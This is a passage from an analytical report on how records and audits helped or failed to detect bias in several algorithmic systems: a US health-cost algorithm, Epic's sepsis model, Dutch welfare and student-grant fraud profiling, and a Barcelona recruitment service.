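The earliest scores in the sample date from 2013, and the researchers submitted their paper in March 2019. The disparity had lasted more than five years by the time they reported it, and it may be much older. A decision log that recorded the target variable and the reason for choosing it might have helped reviewers find the problem sooner.

But the algorithm's target was public knowledge. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that the US health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Anyone who knew both facts had reason to suspect the algorithm of racial bias.

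A written justification for using cost data would probably have sounded sensible. The data are easy to get and well measured, they track illness fairly closely, and the programme existed partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable for these reasons. A reviewer who checked only whether the developers had given a plausible reason would have approved the choice.

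The developers would have had a better chance of finding the fault if the form had required them to write down their assumption that equally ill people cost the same to treat, and to test it for each racial group. The hospital had the data for that test years before the study. The test may not need many patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that identified cost as a biased target in health insurance claims using the records of 1,024 patients. However, the method's developers already knew from the 2019 study to suspect cost, and an auditor of an unfamiliar system would not have that advantage.

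### Audits that take the objective for granted

The case has become a standard example for critics of AI audits. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026), Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that starts after an organisation has chosen a system's objective can approve a harmful one. An auditor might find equal error rates, complete documentation and working controls in a system that should have been predicting something else. The organisation could then present a political choice about whom to help as a technical matter that an independent expert had approved. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering" and don't think it requires anyone to conceal discrimination on purpose.

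They would have every important audit establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains from it and who bears its errors, and who can contest a decision. The auditor would also have to name the stand-ins the developers used and the alternatives they considered. Ragnedda and Ruiu believe that this would have made it impossible to dismiss the difference between cost and need as a minor modelling choice. That seems too confident, given how openly the whole industry used cost. (They also give 46.5% as the result of replacing the cost target, which is the misreading described above.)

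The main reply is that auditors can examine the objective too. Obermeyer and colleagues did so by comparing the scores with patients' health, because the algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. The algorithm meets a standard of equal accuracy about cost, but not one that requires equal scores for equally sick patients. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) has reviewers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The internal audit procedure of Raji and colleagues likewise begins with an ethical review of the proposed use.

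This answers the objection to auditing in general, but not the objection to audits whose scope someone else has set. An auditor hired by a vendor to compare error rates will compare only error rates. An auditor also cannot decide whether a hospital should spend its money on the sickest patients or on those whose care it could make cheaper. The auditor can show that the two aims select different people, and ask a named manager to choose between them and record the reason.

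### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals. Its sepsis model runs inside that software and uses a patient's age, diagnoses, vital signs, test results, medicines and procedures to calculate a score from 0 to 100. The software can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Speed matters because each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

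Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Epic's fact sheet listed AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

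*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, using records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It produced alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis. Staff who followed up every alert would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients, only 183 were not already getting antibiotics promptly from their doctors.

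Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign to charge for treatment. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, considered these codes too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. As with the care programme, the developers had used a convenient administrative record as a proxy for illness.

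Timing also made the model look better than it was. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, since a warning at that stage is of little use. The model also used antibiotics as an input, and doctors prescribe those when they already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, in a later Michigan study of 77,000 adults, the model looked accurate when researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. Its predictions may have partly reflected what doctors had already worked out.

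Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It pointed to another study that had found lower mortality and argued that Michigan had set its alert threshold too low, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. The AUC would have stayed the same, because it does not depend on any one threshold.

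### Why hospitals did not know

The University of Colorado's health system licensed the model in 2017, and Epic released it more widely in 2018. By the time the Michigan study appeared in June 2021, hundreds of hospitals had the model, and some had used it for three or four years.

Evidence that the model might lag behind doctors had been public since February 2019, when Bennett, Russell and colleagues published *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, a study of 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. One of the authors worked for Epic. Measured against diagnosis codes, the model had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score, and the researchers concluded that it was moderately accurate. But the model's score reached their threshold a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors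 often order when they suspect sepsis. They noted that the hospitals' own detection programme might already have picked up some of these patients. The timing result took up one sentence of the two-page paper, and hospitals kept adopting the model.

Doctors and nurses were poorly placed to notice the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that they see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how the model performs across a whole hospital. A nurse might realise that many alerts were false, but she would have had no list of the patients the model missed.

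Managers had little independent information either and, like public bodies that rely on vendors' self-reports, depended on the seller's own account. Wong, Otles and colleagues complained of "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", as quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *A.I. Systems Diagnosing Sepsis*. The model did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. No formal system compared the model's performance between hospitals or collected reports of its failures.

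Any of these hospitals could have run a check like Michigan's if it had kept the scores. It would have needed skilled staff to link the scores to patients' outcomes and settle on a definition of sepsis. Of the five conditions for records to speed up detection, the one most clearly missing was review by someone able to judge the records.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition based on signs of infection and failing organs. Each hospital could also train the model on its own patients' data. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that doctors from leading health organisations had helped to choose the definition.

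The new version predicts sepsis better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured internally. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. The researchers found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed from how common sepsis was in each group.

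False alarms are still a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one copied from another hospital could work badly. The figures also leave out some of the hardest cases, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

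Researchers still disagree about how well the model identifies sepsis before doctors suspect it. Wong and colleagues found that its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 but dropped to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Removing scores that came after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made no such difference.

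The definition of sepsis still affects the result. On the same Massachusetts patients, the AUC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to rate hospitals and 0.85 under one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis. The method of counting can matter even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction counts separately. A single figure in a vendor's document is hard to interpret without both the definition and the method of counting.

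Mass General Brigham tested the model before deciding whether to use it. For more than five months, the software stored a score for every adult patient every 15 minutes without showing it to clinicians, so the alerts could not influence the treatment that researchers later used to identify sepsis. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study provided evidence against the original version, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using it and 95 were using the new one.

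## Three Dutch fraud-detection systems

Someone competent could find the faults in the hospitals' algorithms as soon as they examined the hospitals' own files. Three Dutch public bodies that used software to pick people for fraud checks kept very different records, and the time it took to find the problems also varied widely.

Over six years, Dutch officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefits fraud. The tools they used to look for fraud included an algorithm. The scandal brought down the government in 2021, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts.

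| | DUO (student grants) | Rotterdam (welfare) | Amsterdam (welfare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Hand-written rules | Machine-learned model | Machine-learned model |
| First use on real cases | Pilots from 2009, full use from 2012 | 2017 | Pilot in 2023 |
| Early warnings | At least three complaints before the press investigation | Auditors, by 2021 | Advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates, March 2022 |
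| First measured disparity | Journalists, June 2023 | Journalists, March 2023 | The city itself, May 2022 |
| End of use | June 2023 | Paused in 2021 | Stopped in 2023 |
| What followed | Apology in March 2024, repayments from September 2025, damages due by 2030 | Advisory council on algorithms from 2022 | Return to checks by caseworkers |

### DUO's points system

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. In 2009, the education minister announced a crackdown in response to press reports and questions in parliament about students who falsely claimed to have moved out. DUO piloted a method of selecting suspects and introduced it fully in 2012.

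The selection began with a risk profile, a set of rules written by hand rather than learned by software from examples. The profile gave each student between 0 and 180 points based on three factors, with higher scores for students who were young, in vocational education or living close to their parents. More than 350,000 students received a score between 2012 and 2023, according to Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*.

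A DUO employee went down the list in order of risk and decided whom to check, skipping some students, such as those in student houses or care institutions. A contractor then visited the address or questioned the neighbours. If DUO concluded that the student did not live there, it reclaimed the extra money and could add a fine.

The education ministry later had the consulting firm PwC investigate where the rules had come from. *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) draws on 52 conversations and about 3,500 documents, though two former officials who had worked on the original plan declined to take part. PwC concluded that the procedure rested on practical experience. It found no risk analysis behind the procedure, no formal validation by an expert, and no documented evaluation of how it worked.

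A few employees at DUO and the ministry knew the reasons for the profile, but little of what they knew was written down. Investigators could not recover some of the early analyses because the archiving period had expired. A 2012 document with a seven-year retention period would have disappeared in 2019, four years before investigators wanted it.

DUO reported to the ministry every year, but mainly about money. The reports gave the share of checked grants that DUO had cut to the lower rate for students living at home. Such a figure can make a biased selection look successful. Suppose that 5% of students in each of two groups cheat, and that the agency visits 120 of every 1,000 students in one group and 20 of every 1,000 in the other. It will catch six cheats in the first group and one in the second, and its staff may conclude that they are right to focus on the first group.

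The agency had better evidence than this in the random samples of students it drew in 2014 and 2017, which show how common misuse is among students whom no profile has selected. When analysts finally used these samples to test the profile, age and level of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only among students in higher education. The education minister reported these results to parliament in the Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024). DUO therefore had data that could have cast doubt on two of its three criteria up to nine years before it stopped using them.

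### The lawyers who saw many cases

Each student knew only about their own visit, but lawyers who defended many students could compare cases. In June 2023 the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative platform Investico and the programme NOS op 3 published a survey of these lawyers. Of the 70 they approached, 32 supplied information about 376 court cases. The student had a migrant background in 367 of those cases (98%), according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023), and DUO was losing one case in four.

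The survey was a weak measurement because more than half the lawyers did not contribute, and students who go to court may differ from those who pay. It also did not establish how many students with a migrant background DUO had checked in total. But the signal was so strong that these weaknesses hardly mattered. Official data later showed that between 79% and 85% of the students who filed objections with DUO had a non-European migration background.

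DUO first said that it had never received a warning about discrimination, but Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* revealed that two lawyers and a student had already reported their suspicions of ethnic profiling. The agency kept objections only on paper, so finding a pattern meant reading the files by hand. After the press reports, staff read through eleven years of objections and appeals and found two that raised the question of profiling. A better filing system would have brought these together sooner, but two complaints in eleven years would not have proved much without data on who was being checked.

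The minister stopped the risk-based selection at once, and DUO began choosing students for checks at random. In July 2023 the data protection authority opened an investigation. DUO had asked for an audit of its own the previous December, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO to be investigated by Data Protection Authority* (2023).

### Measuring discrimination without data on ethnicity

DUO did not use students' nationality or background in its checks and held no such data on them. Missing data of this kind is a common problem, because European data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnicity, religion and health. Auditors tried three ways around it.

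PwC matched students' home addresses to figures from the national statistics office, CBS, on the share of residents with a migration background in each neighbourhood. It treated students from neighbourhoods with a high share as the minority group. It used the American four-fifths rule to test for bias, since the EU has no equivalent. Because being selected for a check is a burden rather than an opportunity, PwC divided the majority's chance of selection by the minority's, and took a result below 0.8 as a sign of bias. It concluded that DUO had probably checked students from these neighbourhoods more often than their risk scores would explain.

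A neighbourhood is an imprecise substitute for a person's background. For example, an agency might check 6% of students with a migration background and 1% of the others, a ratio of six to one. If 60% of students in "high" neighbourhoods and 15% of those elsewhere have a migration background, the agency checks 4% of students in the high neighbourhoods and 1.75% in the rest, a ratio of 2.3 to one. Comparing neighbourhoods can therefore reveal a disparity but make it look much smaller than it is.

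CBS has data on where people and their parents were born. In 2024 it matched this data to DUO's files on more than 300,000 grant recipients from several years and returned only totals for groups of more than ten people, so neither DUO nor the auditors, the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, learned any individual student's background. Algorithm Audit reported the results in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024).

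The main results come from 2014, when the grant still covered students at every level. From 2015 to 2023, new students in higher education could not get it. The profile classified students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and DUO's staff manually selected them for home visits 6.2 times as often. These ratios correspond to 0.5 and 0.16 on PwC's scale, far below 0.8. Students with a non-European background were three times as likely to receive a visit that uncovered no misuse.

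This separated the effect of the rules from the effect of the people who applied them. The rules created a disparity because students with a non-European background were more often in the lowest levels of vocational education and more often lived near their parents. Staff then widened the disparity when they selected students manually. Even among students the profile classed as high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select one with a non-European background. An auditor who tested only the algorithm would have missed most of the disparity.

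Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggested that the work instructions could have caused the disparity in manual selection. Exempting student houses, for instance, might favour students of Dutch origin. How the disparity arose was outside the scope of its study. According to PwC, DUO's selection could not be reproduced, so a log of the reason for each choice would have been especially useful.

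Nobody can tell from the linked data whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because DUO had looked for misuse unevenly and the random samples were too small.

Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, used clustering to try to find the disadvantaged group without any data on students' backgrounds. Their software starts with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly picks the cluster in which high-risk classification varies most and splits it into two groups of students with similar characteristics. The researchers then test on fresh data whether the cluster with the most high-risk classifications differs from everyone else, correcting for the number of comparisons to limit false alarms.

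The most affected cluster contained more vocational students, more students living near their parents, and more who were aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This matched what the CBS data showed about students with a non-European background. However, DUO used the same three characteristics to calculate the score, so this finding was to be expected. An auditor can use the result to see which students the rules affect most, but someone still has to know or find out who those students are. Holstege and colleagues describe the tool as a starting point for human experts, not a replacement for demographic data.

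Having a statistics office make the link is clearly the best of the three methods when it is possible. It worked for DUO ten years after the event because the agency had kept each student's score and the outcome of each step. DUO's operational records were much better than its records of the system's design.

### Apology and repayment

On 1 March 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the cabinet for indirect discrimination, the legal term for a neutral-looking rule that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. Ministerie van OCW (2024) called PwC's conclusions painful. The CBS data that arrived two months later suggested the bias was even stronger than PwC had thought.

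In October a court in Overijssel threw out the evidence against one student because the selection had been discriminatory. The next minister expected other judges to do the same. On 11 November 2024 he announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the profile between 2012 and June 2023, for an estimated 10,000 students. The reversals would cost about €47 million, plus some €14 million to carry out. He acknowledged that students who had cheated would get their money back too. On the same day the data protection authority published its finding that DUO had broken data protection law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

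Repayments began in September 2025. In April 2026 the government accepted liability for further damage (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2026). It will offer €500 to each of about 12,000 students who received a visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to each of about 10,000 who had to pay. The total cost is about €80 million, half of it for administration. The work should be complete in 2030, 18 years after the profile came into full use.

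Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a state commission on discrimination and racism has since advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services, and cited DUO as an example.

### Rotterdam's risk scores

Rotterdam used a machine-learned model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture built it, and the city used it from 2017 to 2021, according to the web page *rotterdam risk score*. The model scored roughly 30,000 recipients using hundreds of details about their lives. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* lists address, mental health history and hobbies among them. Investigators could check the bank statements of people with high scores or visit their homes, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Some people lost their benefits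 because of small errors.

Rotterdam's audit office examined the system while it was in use and warned that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of the data could bias the results. The city paused the model in 2021 after these warnings, according to a WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center.

Some later accounts credit journalists with ending the system. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, dates its end to 2023, after an exposé by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. By then the model had been out of use for about two years, though the journalists may have ended any chance of its return. This matters for judging the value of records, because auditors with official access were the first to raise concerns. They warned of a risk of bias but did not demonstrate that the model discriminated.

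For the demonstration, Lighthouse Reports needed three things that governments rarely release: the training data, the code and the file containing the finished model, which lets its holder calculate scores. Its reporters spent two years searching and sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Rotterdam eventually supplied all three, partly because city officials sent the reporters key information by accident, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023).

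The code shows how the city turned a person's file into numbers, the model file turns those numbers into a score, and the training data show whose cases the model learned from. With all three, the reporters could rebuild the system and score as many people as they liked, without waiting for the city to investigate anyone. An outsider with only the code could have listed the factors but not known how much each one counted.

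In an article at the Pulitzer Center, Lighthouse Reports and WIRED found that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender and had basic flaws that made it inaccurate as well as unfair. It scored women, parents and non-native speakers of Dutch, among others, as more suspicious. The tests measured these scores, not how many people the city wrongly investigated because of them.

Rotterdam could have run these tests at any time from 2017, since it had everything the journalists later obtained. It told the journalists it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Similarly, the hospitals that held years of sepsis scores did not compare them with patients' outcomes.

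van Schie and colleagues argue that nobody needed a statistical test. In their view, anyone who had examined the categories in the model against the history of Dutch welfare policy could have identified the bias before the city used it. This is plausible for a model that takes in people's mental health and language skills. It's much less so for DUO's profile, whose three criteria look harmless, and Amsterdam's experience shows that removing suspicious categories may not be enough.

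In 2022 Rotterdam set up the Algoritmeadviesraad, an advisory council of academic experts on algorithms, which met the city council that December.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to avoid these problems. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to an investigator, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's initial screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. According to one document, the projected savings were €2.4 million a year.

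The team chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score. It used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and also tried to exclude substitutes for them, such as postcodes. Any application that scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator, who had to decide whether it deserved a closer look. Staff received instructions and training on not trusting the model too readily.

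The training data had a weakness. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up the habits of the staff who had chosen and judged them. City investigators had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. All this was on record before the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that journalists asked for the documents, code and data in January 2023 and, somewhat to their surprise, got them immediately.

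### Consultation and its objections

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not approve it. City staff first presented the model to the council in autumn 2021 and explained the data and the factors.

In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also considered the use of applicants' year of birth discriminatory and objected to the lack of democratic control. The team removed age and some other factors but continued the experiment. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared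 another scandal.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, did not think it legitimate to judge people by data on past behaviour. He also warned that even if the city made the model fair to migrants as a whole, it could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases are hard to detect because smaller groups have fewer cases.

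The elected city council had less say than either. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, learned of the project in March 2023, when the city had been working on it for years and was about to start the pilot.

### The bias tests

Amsterdam first tested its model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In May 2022 the results showed a strong bias. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag a person with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

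The answer depended on the definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for the original model that allow four definitions to be compared.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
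| False discovery rate | Share with nothing to investigate among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. As with the American model that predicts reoffending, the measures conflict because the groups' recorded rates differ. Calculations from the table show that staff judged about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones worth investigating. If those judgments were themselves biased, any measure that depends on them could be misleading.

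Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly between groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. The city wrote down the choice and its reasons, so outsiders could later dispute them.

The team also measured the caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before they automate a task. Caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

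To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose there are 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled that way. A model trained on these cases will tend to give higher scores to people who resemble the non-Western group. The team could count each labelled non-Western case as 0.83 of a case and each labelled Western case as 1.25, and swap the two weights for the unlabelled cases. After weighting, half of each group would have the label, and the model would be less likely to associate it with nationality.

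After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate had grown, and so had a gap between parents and people without children. The city had not tested for the effect on parents. Lighthouse Reports found it later by asking the city to run further tests on its data.

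### What happened in the live pilot

Amsterdam tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications between April and August 2023, though accounts of the exact dates vary. The bias reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. According to the journalists, it also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

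The extra investigations probably happened because more than half the training cases had been worth investigating, far more than in real life, which made the cut-off of 0.56 too low. The city could have raised it. The new bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 11% of women and 9% of men among 1,600 applicants, the gap could easily be due to chance.

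The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no parallel decisions to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a human reviewing the same applications. Both accounts say the city stopped because it could not rule out discrimination.

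Even Amsterdam's records had gaps. When the city repeated parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were much the same. The national Algorithm Register's entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, was last edited in September 2025. It lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that the system treats groups more equally than caseworkers do.

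In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. De Koning's team had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the scrutiny work?

De Koning and others on the team can point to a good result. They set out what the model had to achieve, tested it before it could hurt anyone, found a bias and tried to correct it. The city stopped the project when the correction failed. About 1,600 people went through the live system, compared with more than 350,000 at DUO. The tests also revealed a bias among caseworkers that nobody had measured before.

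Critics reply that the city should never have started. De Zwart said the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still continued with "fundamentally a bad idea". Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said her group had opposed the pilot partly because it might discriminate. IJmker thought the many protocols had distracted the city from political questions, such as whether profiling is acceptable at all. A colleague of hers would have preferred to spend the money on staff who talk to people in need.

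The critics are right that no bias test could have answered the Participation Council's main objection, which was that the city should not process everyone's data to catch a few offenders. That objection would apply equally to a model that treated all groups the same. The city had it in writing 20 months before abandoning the model. But nobody could tell from the critics' general suspicion of bias which groups the model would harm. Only measurement showed that the direction of the bias changed between the two tests.

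Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that when Amsterdam stopped the model, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers and then postponed it several times.

### Records and speed of detection

The simplest comparison suggests that records help people find problems sooner. DUO had written down little about its reasons, and its system was in full use for 11 years before anyone publicly identified the pattern. Rotterdam's auditors issued their warning within about four years. Amsterdam found its first bias before the model had affected anyone.

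But three cases cannot establish that the records caused the difference. Amsterdam started last, after the childcare benefits scandal, when officials knew how much political damage a biased algorithm could do. Officials who worry about discrimination are likely both to keep good records and to look for bias, so Amsterdam might have found the problem quickly even with poor records. The systems also differed in design. The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Holstege and colleagues report a warning from the chair of the Dutch data protection authority that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in government, and a system with no records and no journalists investigating it would not appear in any comparison.

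Events within each case are better evidence. Rotterdam had its code, model and training data from the start but never used them to test for bias, so having records was not enough. DUO had random samples that could have tested its criteria, but for years it didn't use them for this purpose. In Amsterdam, the team found the bias by running a planned test with a stated measure of fairness. The documents helped by committing the city to that measure in advance and by letting outsiders check the result, including the effect on parents that the city had missed. Verma and colleagues warn that auditing a system only after it is in use can delay remedies and let harm spread, which closely describes the DUO case.

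In these cases, records most clearly affected the remedy. DUO knows exactly which students, about 22,000 in all, received visits under the full procedure, so it can offer them compensation directly. Its pilots between 2009 and 2012 used the same kind of selection on up to 4,000 more, but it has no accurate list of them. Those former students will have to notice an announcement on DUO's website and come forward themselves.

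## A hiring service in Barcelona with missing records

DUO had kept the result of each step but not its staff's reasons, so auditors could measure the discrimination but could not fully explain it. Galdón-Clavell (2026) had the same problem in *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona Activa published in August 2026. Barcelona Activa is the city council's economic development agency, and it finds candidates for employers with vacancies. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.

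The data run from September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a person the agency considered for ten jobs appears ten times. The entries give the candidate's sex, age, education and country of origin, the job's sector, salary and hours, and how far the candidate got in the hiring process. They contain nothing about skills or work experience.

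### Seven stages from vacancy to job

| Stage | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer describes the job, its requirements and its pay | A written procedure for spotting requirements that might exclude a group |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes on the vacancy | Any way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into search terms | The keywords the analyst chose |
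| 4. Search | TalentClue filters and ranks candidates' profiles | The filters the analyst used, and the platform's method |
| 5. Results | TalentClue returns the profiles that match | The candidates the search excluded |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst reviews the profiles and picks some | The reasons for choosing or rejecting anyone |
| 7. Employer's choice | The employer interviews people and decides | Systematic data on what happened next |

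TalentClue's filters include sex and age. An analyst could have removed everyone over 50 from a search without leaving a trace.

The agency may since have tightened the first stage. A later protocol from Barcelona Activa bars vacancies that pay less than the minimum in its own salary study for that type of job.

### Who reached the shortlist

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of the people employers hired, a difference that could be due to chance. These shares imply that women were about 93% as likely as men to be hired, well above the four-fifths mark. Shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job were less equal.

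| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The mid-salary gap is far too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but the ratio is only just below the 0.8 threshold. Another 13 shortlisted women per 10,000 would have raised the ratio to 0.8. Women's share also fell in some sectors between the search and the shortlist. In real estate and architecture, it fell from 27.0% of the candidates whom the agency matched to vacancies to 14.6% of those on shortlists. In healthcare, it rose by 4.9 percentage points.

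Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in 10 of 285 cases (3.51%) and men in 11.89% of cases, a ratio of 0.295. The 285 are probably entries rather than people, since the audit compares them with more than 240,000 each for men and women. A few people whom analysts rejected many times could therefore account for much of the gap. The agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but this is weak evidence of discrimination. It forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, and at that rate it would have forwarded one or two of the 285.

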